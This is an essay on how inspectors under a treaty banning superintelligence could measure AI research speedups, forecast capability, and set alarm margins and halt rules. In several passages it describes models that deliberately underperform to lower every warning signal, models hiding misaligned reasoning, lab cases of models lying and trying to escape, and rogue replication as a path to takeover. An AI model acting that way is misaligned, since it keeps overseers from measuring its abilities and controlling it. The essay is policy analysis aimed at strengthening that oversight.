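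People can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. In METR's trial in early 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but they took 19% longer with it (confidence interval 2% to 39%; METR, 2026). METR thinks programmers probably gain more from newer tools, but it couldn't measure the gain well in a follow-up because lower pay had changed who took part and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once.

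Reported speedups also depend on what people are asked. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents reported a median speedup of three times with AI, but a median increase in the value of their work of only 1.4 to 2 times. The two can differ because people may spend the time they save on less valuable work, such as making charts nobody needs. Anthropic's threshold measures how quickly the company's models improve, which is different from both.

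Anthropic had earlier reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes that figure literally. On that reading, Anthropic would do equally well with no AI if each technical employee could instead do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. According to the post, this is very unlikely to be true of Mythos. Researchers could ask about this trade-off directly in surveys, which would at least make the answers comparable.

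Counting output avoids some of these problems but creates others. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before 2025, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the real gain. If coding and all other work count equally toward a researcher's output, as in Cotra's formula, eight times as much useful code would multiply output by √8, or about 2.8. The gain would be smaller if AI writes longer code for the same purpose.

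### Nearer automation or a lasting feedback loop

METR's finding may be better evidence of what today's models can do than of what happens next. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers it fairly clear that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than expected, because models are already better at it and are improving faster than he had realised. He finds much weaker evidence that, once research is automated, progress will keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence.

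The second conclusion depends on how much further improvement each improvement brings. Suppose a gain of ten points speeds up research enough to bring another six points early, those six bring 3.6, and so on. The gains add up to 25 points and the acceleration dies out. If each gain instead brought a further gain 1.2 times as large, the gains would keep growing. In the first few months, an evaluator might see a similar speed-up in both cases.

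Davidson breaks the loop into three links:

- **From better models to more research labour.** Recent models added much more labour than he expected, so he now thinks this link is much stronger.
- **From more labour to more research effort.** A doubled pace without faster growth in compute rules out the view that a shortage of chips would block any speed-up. But the shortage could still take effect later, and some methods may only work in larger models, which need more training compute.
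- **From more research effort to better models.** He thinks this link is slightly stronger than before, because progress partly became easier for reasons unrelated to AI's help, such as reinforcement learning.

METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This is evidence against an early shortage, but Anthropic redacted the analysis. Davidson expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster even without a lasting feedback loop.

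The first conclusion is more useful to an evaluator judging whether a system is close to the forbidden level, because it concerns what models can already do. The second affects how much time would remain after an alarm. Cotra warns that a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year, but this assumes that the acceleration keeps compounding, which one year of data can't establish.

### What a change of pace can miss

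AI research gets measurably faster only after a system has helped with it for some time. Developers have to finish the model, give it to their staff, use it to build a successor and test that successor before the first model's effect appears in the trend. A checkpoint still in training has not yet affected the pace, so this sign reflects the ability of earlier models. The new system could be far more capable than they were.

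An unchanged pace of AI research is weak evidence that a system is safe. A company might have too few chips to test the system's ideas, or might restrict the system's use for security reasons. The system might also be dangerously good at something other than AI research, such as breaking into computer networks.

The pace can also change without much help from AI. For example, the pace on Epoch AI's index nearly doubled around the time that reasoning models arrived in 2024. An alarm based only on the trend would have come close to going off then, although people were doing nearly all the research. Anthropic guards against this by requiring a plausible link to automation, but the alarm then depends on a judgement about causes. The cause of the faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026 is also hard to judge, since the company may have been catching up after a delay.

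The choice of baseline can distort the comparison too. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 would make the later speed-up look larger than it was. But if AI was already helping noticeably in 2025, the baseline pace includes some of that help, and the ratio understates AI's total effect. An inspectorate should fix the baseline years in advance so that a company can't choose them after seeing the results.

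Nearly all the useful data belongs to the companies being judged. Anthropic allowed METR's investigation voluntarily, could decline individual requests and had the right to redact the report. A company that expected an alarm to halt its training would have a strong reason to share less. Inspectors would need a legal right to each internal model's scores, the date staff began using it, and the company's compute and hiring records. They could then keep trade secrets from the public without letting the company decide which evidence reached the people responsible for the alarm.

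## Deciding whether the threshold is near

An evaluator with results from every measurement may still not know whether to stop a training run. The results describe a checkpoint that is already weeks old, but the decision depends on how capable a system the developer could have before the next round of tests. Evaluators therefore need a forecast of capability and a rule for when that forecast is bad enough to halt training.

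### Bounding the next six months

METR made such a forecast in November 2025 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI programming model. The model's 50% time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, and a model that fails about half of its three-hour tasks is not a superintelligence. METR also asked how capable OpenAI's models could become within six months, and whether that would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

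To find an upper bound, METR resampled its data many times. Each sample gave slightly different estimates of the new model's horizon and the growth rate for OpenAI's models. METR projected each growth rate forward as if the model had existed 60 days earlier, since OpenAI might have been using an equally capable model internally. For each future date, it took the horizon that 97.5% of the projections fell below. For April 2026 this was 13 hours 25 minutes, about five times the measured horizon. METR thought most other reasonable versions of the calculation would give less than 20 hours, so it used 20 hours as the bound.

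METR then compared that bound with two abilities it regards as precursors of an AI takeover: speeding up AI researchers more than tenfold, and "rogue replication", in which an AI system acquires and keeps the resources to run without human control. METR thought a system with a 20-hour horizon was unlikely to bring a tenfold speed-up and very unlikely to manage rogue replication. Such a system would still fail about half of its 20-hour tasks, and models usually do worse in messy real work than on benchmarks. A tenfold speed-up would also require almost full automation of engineering, because reviewing AI-written code can take more than a tenth of the time needed to write it by hand.

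The forecast is hard to check even now, because METR has since enlarged its task suite. GPT-5's time horizon is about 1.55 times as long on the new suite, so the forecast's 13-hour upper bound would be roughly 21 hours there. Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, exceeded the 16 hours that METR's tasks can reliably measure, so nobody can tell whether it passed 21. The bound also covered only OpenAI's models, and Mythos Preview is Anthropic's, so an inspectorate would need a bound for each developer's models.

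METR's old suite could hardly have confirmed the bound either. When METR combined the best result any model had achieved on each task into one hypothetical model, its horizon was only about 10 hours. If a forecast goes beyond the range of the test, evaluators need harder tasks ready before the forecast date.

The calculation assumes no exceptional breakthrough and no unusually large increase in compute, the two cases that matter most for a treaty on superintelligence. Inspectors could rule out a surprise increase in compute by requiring developers to declare their plans, but a breakthrough might surprise the developers too.

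METR's previous assessment, of GPT-5, covered "further incremental development", which METR defined as a gain no larger than the one from o3 to GPT-5. METR now considers this definition circular, because it assumes a limit on the gain that the forecast is meant to bound. It prefers to define the period by time or compute. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a similar approach at Anthropic, which argued that its conclusion also applied to future models within a specified scope. A bound tied to the calendar is more useful to an inspectorate, which can schedule the next test before the bound expires.

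Renewing the bound matters because it can become outdated within months. METR judged that its first precursor was unlikely to be reached in the six months to spring 2026, and it was probably right. But by October, 11 months after that judgement, Cotra was estimating, with great uncertainty, a roughly tenfold gain in research labour at Anthropic, which is about the level of that precursor.

Anthropic has since applied a forward-looking test to itself. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that on November 10 the company declared that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, "based on what we expect from future models". A day earlier, in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had said that this model didn't meet the threshold, though with some uncertainty. The statements are compatible because the system card covered a single model, while the declaration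 concerned the company's direction. A treaty should act on judgements about a developer's direction, since by the time a finished model meets the definition, the developer has already broken the ban.

### How far below the limit the alarm has to be

Suppose negotiators did manage to place the forbidden level on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The alarm would have to sound some way below it. The required margin extends the earlier bound on unseen gains to include decision time, measurement error and a possible jump:

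margin = *r* × (*T* + *E* + *D*)/12 + *e* + *j*,

where *r* is again the growth in points per year, *T*, *E* and *D* are the months between tests, to evaluate and to decide, *e* is the measurement error and *j* is the allowance for a jump.

The following numbers are illustrative. If developers test a system every two months, take two weeks to evaluate the results and then a month to decide what to do, the system could keep improving for 3.5 months after a test it only just passed. If it improves by 14 points a year, it would gain about four points in that time. Adding six points for measurement error puts the alarm about ten points below the forbidden level.

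| Pace | Growth in 3.5 months | Measurement error | Allowance for a jump | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 points a year | 4 | 6 | none | 10 |
| 28 points a year | 8 | 6 | none | 14 |
| 14 points a year | 4 | 6 | 6 | 16 |
| 28 points a year | 8 | 6 | 6 | 20 |

A doubled pace is realistic because the pace on this index nearly doubled in 2024, and METR thinks Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled since. The six-point jump is about how far Mythos Preview exceeded the earlier trend on Anthropic's related index. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists sudden changes in capability with scale as a limitation of its case that misalignment risk is low.

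Allowing six points for measurement error is cautious but not extreme. The relevant error for an alarm is how far the true ability could lie above the reading. In a table from Epoch AI, Google's Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) scores 154.0, and the top of its interval is 158.4, a difference of 4.4 points. For one reading of Claude Fable 5, the difference was more than eight points. The error may also grow as systems improve, since Kinniment and colleagues report that the relevant capabilities are getting harder to measure.

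Adding the error and the jump assumes that both go wrong at once. If they are independent, an engineer might combine them as √(6² + 6²), or about 8.5 points instead of 12. The smaller margin would be sensible for a repairable bridge, but Scher and colleagues argue that a treaty on superintelligence could not survive one failure. On that view, the simple sum is better.

If every alarm reading paused training automatically, the system would not improve during the month spent deciding. Together with monthly tests, this would reduce the margin at the old pace (first row) only from ten points to about eight, because most of that margin is measurement error. In the second row, the same changes would reduce it from 14 points to between nine and ten. An inspectorate therefore gains more from pausing before it deliberates when progress is faster.

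The harder problem is that nobody knows where the forbidden level is on the scale. The best public models score about 174. With a ten-point margin, the alarm should already be sounding if the forbidden level is 184 or lower. With a 20-point margin, it should be sounding if the level is 194 or lower. At 14 points a year, the leading models would reach 194 in about 17 months.

Choosing when to raise the alarm is hard even with a confident guess about the range. Suppose, for illustration, that the forbidden level is equally likely to be anywhere between 190 and 230, and that the alarm should come at least ten points before it. An alarm at 180 would always be early enough. An alarm at 190 would allow about eight and a half more months of ordinary progress, but would have a 25% chance of coming too late. Better tests can't remove that risk, because it comes from not knowing where the forbidden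 level is.

### Missed alarms against false ones

How much risk of a late alarm is acceptable depends on what each mistake costs. If a missed alarm costs *M*, a false one costs *F*, and *p* is the probability that the system is about to cross the limit, stopping has the lower expected cost when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If missing a real crossing is nine times as bad as stopping needlessly, evaluators should act once the probability of a crossing reaches 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, they should act at 1%.

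Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the ratio is enormous and that people who worry about over-regulating AI have their priorities wrong. She also thinks a halt is unlikely to last extremely long, because people won't forget about a technology with such large benefits. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, take the same side on the narrower question of which uses of compute to restrict. They openly prefer a rule that errs toward false positives over one that errs toward false negatives.

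Anthropic's chief executive sees much greater harm in stopping. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because of AI's benefits and partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The second reason is much weaker if an international limit also binds rivals and inspectors can verify it. A false alarm would then delay the benefits for everyone without giving anyone the lead.

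Grace's argument leaves out another harm of false alarms. A treaty lasts only as long as its members comply, and repeatedly halting harmless systems gives them a reason to leave or to ignore the next alarm. This is a good reason to keep false alarms short and limit the disruption they cause, but not to make alarms rare.

Whoever reports a result can also weaken a warning by rounding. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's public August report called its research speed-up less than twofold, although the private indicator was 1.97, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. An alarm should use the top of the plausible range, so that a reading just under the threshold doesn't count as a pass.

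### One signal or several

An inspectorate with several instruments must also decide how many must give a warning before it acts. Suppose it has four, each of which flags 70% of dangerous systems and 10% of harmless ones. If their mistakes are independent, the results are as follows.

| Warnings needed to act | Dangerous systems missed | False alarms per round of tests | Chance of a false alarm in six rounds |
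|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 0.8% | 34% | 92% |
| At least two | 8% | 5% | 28% |
| At least three | 35% | 0.4% | 2% |
| All four | 76% | 0.01% | 0.06% |

Each of the four instruments is fairly good, but requiring all four to agree would make the alarm nearly useless. Diplomats may still be drawn to such a rule because it looks rigorous and would rarely stop anyone. Acting on any single warning would miss almost nothing but would produce a false alarm in most years.

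A two-stage rule gets most of the benefit of both. One warning would pause the run for a full evaluation, and two would stop it until the treaty body agreed to a restart. With six rounds a year, false warnings would cause about two pauses a year, or four weeks of idle time if each evaluation took two weeks. The full evaluation would have to catch the dangerous systems that set off only one instrument, nearly 8% of all dangerous systems in this example. A developer's refusal to supply data should also count as a warning, because otherwise hiding evidence would become the easiest way to pass.

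Assuming that the instruments err independently is optimistic. If all four always made the same mistakes, they would be no better than one, and the inspectorate would miss 30% of dangerous systems whatever rule it used. Benchmarks, the combined index and time horizons share some sources of error, because they all rely heavily on programming and mathematics, and a model that deliberately underperformed could lower all three. The inspectorate should therefore choose signals that fail for different reasons, such as pretraining loss, which doesn't depend on the model attempting a task, and the pace of a company's research, which doesn't depend on any particular test of the new checkpoint.

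OpenAI and Anthropic both want to use several measures, but neither has published a rule for what to do when the measures conflict. This happened in 2026, when OpenAI's loss fell much faster than before but the capability indices did not rise any faster. Under the two-stage rule, the faster fall in loss alone would have justified a pause for testing but not a longer stop.

### What evaluators have to see

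Each part of the margin depends on information that only the developer has.

| What inspectors would need | What they would learn from it |
|---|---|
| Dated scores for every internal checkpoint | The current reading and the pace of progress |
| Planned compute and forecast loss for coming runs | How much a system could gain before the next test |
| Copies they may fine-tune, with the reasoning visible | How much ability ordinary tests miss |
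| Records of how staff use AI and compute | Whether AI is speeding up the research |

METR, for example, had no right to this information when it made its forecast for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It accepted OpenAI's assurances without verifying them, including that OpenAI had shared any technique known to raise performance drastically and hadn't trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning. The evaluation lasted about two weeks. Eight days after METR first got access, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the checkpoint, so METR had to collect its results again. OpenAI also had to approve the report. METR understood this as a check for confidential material and changed no conclusions, but it told readers not to treat the arrangement as robust formal oversight.

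Almost a year later, METR reviewed Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or training. They found the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. If limited capability is the main reason to think a model is safe, underestimating that capability can remove most of the case for its safety.

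For this review, METR's reviewers had only Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or redacted any part of it, but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after Anthropic's feedback. The internal report contained examples missing from the public version, and these led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

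Access has improved since. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic gave six METR staff desks, company hardware, and nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk-assessment team. Anthropic no longer holds a veto over the publication of their risk analysis. It kept the right to redact confidential material and used it heavily in METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed, but METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on redacted evidence.

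An international body could divide access to the evidence this way. Inspectors would see everything, the officials who decide on a halt would see the readings with their uncertainty and any dissent among the inspectors, and the public would see the conclusion and how much of it rested on secret evidence. The inspectors' nationality is the hard part. A company may worry about its secrets reaching other developers, but a government would worry far more about a rival's inspectors taking them back to their own country. A small resident team could run agreed tests on the developer's machines and send out only agreed results, but every government would then have to trust people who had seen evidence that its own experts hadn't.

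The power to stop a run can't remain with the company. Amodei proposes letting governments block internal training and deployment as well as public releases, under a defined administrative process that avoids arbitrary decisions. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports this but thinks contested judgement calls are unavoidable in the present state of risk assessment. In a treaty, governments will put pressure on whoever makes the calls that affect their companies, so it helps to fix as many triggers as possible in advance.

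### Whether anyone could read the warning signs

Some people doubt that even an inspectorate with full access would understand what it saw. In *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the MIRI researchers who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, make this case with a submersible accident. OceanGate, which took paying customers to the wreck of the Titanic, fitted its submersible with acoustic sensors and strain gauges. When critics said that the carbon-fibre hull would fail, the company answered that the sensors would give warning. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang, and the gauges recorded a permanent change in the strain on the hull. Nobody at the company treated it as an emergency. The submersible made a few more deep dives before it imploded in June 2023, killing everyone aboard.

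With a mature theory of carbon-fibre hulls, the operators would have known which readings were dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI has no such theory, so more measurement won't help much. In *Will there be warning shots?* they add that the signs are unlikely to be clear, since an AI that is a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet. They note that models have already lied to their developers and tried to escape in laboratory tests, and that most people reacted little. They would rather halt frontier development now than wait for a clearer sign.

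This is a strong objection to any fixed number in a treaty. A limit of 200 on the Epoch index would be like a maximum strain chosen by people who didn't know when the hull would break. The objection is weaker against a rule that stops training after any large unexplained change. OceanGate could have grounded the submersible after the bang without any theory of carbon fibre, then had the hull examined. Its director of marine operations had refused to authorise crewed tests until the hull was scanned for flaws, and the company fired him. That is a reason to give the authority to stop training to people the developer can't dismiss.

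Engineers know how to scan a hull, but evaluators have no equivalent test to show that a paused model is safely below the treaty's forbidden level, so they would have to restart the run on a judgement or leave it stopped. They may also get no warning if AI can go from harmless to uncontrollable between one checkpoint and the next, as a hull can fail in milliseconds.

Other critics deny that AI has a single level of intelligence for an evaluator to track. AI abilities have not arrived in the order we would expect in people. Language models could pass professional exams while they still miscounted the letters in a word. But a general score is still informative, because Ho and colleagues found that one ability score per model explained most of the variation in benchmark results. The score is much worse at predicting which ability will come next.

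If dangerous skills rise together, an overall score tracks them well, but they may all arrive at about the same time, with few partial warnings. If they rise separately, evaluators will probably see some of them in isolation first, but the overall score is a poor guide to any one skill. Nobody knows which pattern future systems will more closely follow, so an inspectorate should track the overall score and also test the most dangerous skills separately.

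Yudkowsky has also long argued that AI will have no fire alarm, no signal so widely recognised that people can act on it without looking foolish. Grace replied that a fire alarm is the wrong model, because people can come to act together in other ways as evidence and discussion accumulate. The growth of public concern about AI supports Grace, but an inspectorate can't wait for opinion to shift during a training run. An international limit would be an attempt to create such a signal. If governments agree beforehand which readings trigger a halt, no official has to be the first to say that a particular system is too dangerous.

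### Successive limits

The developers' proposals set a series of nearer thresholds, so that no one needs to know where the final one is. OpenAI, for example, proposes common limits, each tied to a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Kaplan also wants shared measures for pacing, to avoid AI that improves itself without human oversight.

Steps of this kind suit evaluators, who only have to judge whether a checkpoint has moved clearly beyond the systems they have already examined. Their instruments are good enough for that. Every stop also lets them learn how the last readings related to actual abilities, which is the trial and error that Yudkowsky and Soares say the field needs. The two would answer that the learning works only if no step is fatal. In the earlier illustration, where the forbidden level was equally likely to be anywhere from 190 to 230, a step from 190 to 197 would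 have a 17.5% chance of crossing it. Taking smaller steps lowers the risk of each one, but not the total risk of the whole climb.

The plan also has a different purpose from a ban. A company that reaches each milestone may always continue, so the steps lead up to superintelligence and past it. A treaty that forbids superintelligence would need to make one of the limits final, and negotiators would again need to know where to put it. Successive limits would be valuable because they would postpone that decision until there was more evidence, but negotiators would still have to make it.

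Amodei's version limits use as well as training. Nobody could use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones for perhaps 60 to 90 days after its developer finished it, and a government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has committed to a 14-day wait as an experiment. Lifland estimates that the 60-to-90-day wait, if it applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These are medians from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty. Two or three months in which nobody could use the new model for research would give an inspectorate enough time to evaluate it fully and make a decision.

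Lifland's model also suggests that if an alarm triggers a halt under a treaty, the halt should cover the researchers' work and their chips as well as the pretraining run. In the model, delaying one run by six weeks while research continues would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, because the company would keep finding better methods in the meantime.

For this reason, Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, prefer capping the compute that companies use to improve AI. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a runaway acceleration in AI progress, by about a year. The cap doesn't depend on detecting that the threshold is near, since auditors only have to check how a company divides its chips. Larsen and Dean think the cap is probably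 not enough by itself and would use the year to agree on a more durable measure.

A cap slows all AI progress, including progress that a limit on superintelligence alone is meant to allow. It also becomes less effective over time because, as Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* argues, compute is an increasingly unreliable guide to capability. But a loose cap could make the alarm more dependable. If it halved the previous pace, a system would gain two points instead of four during the 3.5 months of testing and deciding, and evaluators would have twice as long to study each level of ability before the next.
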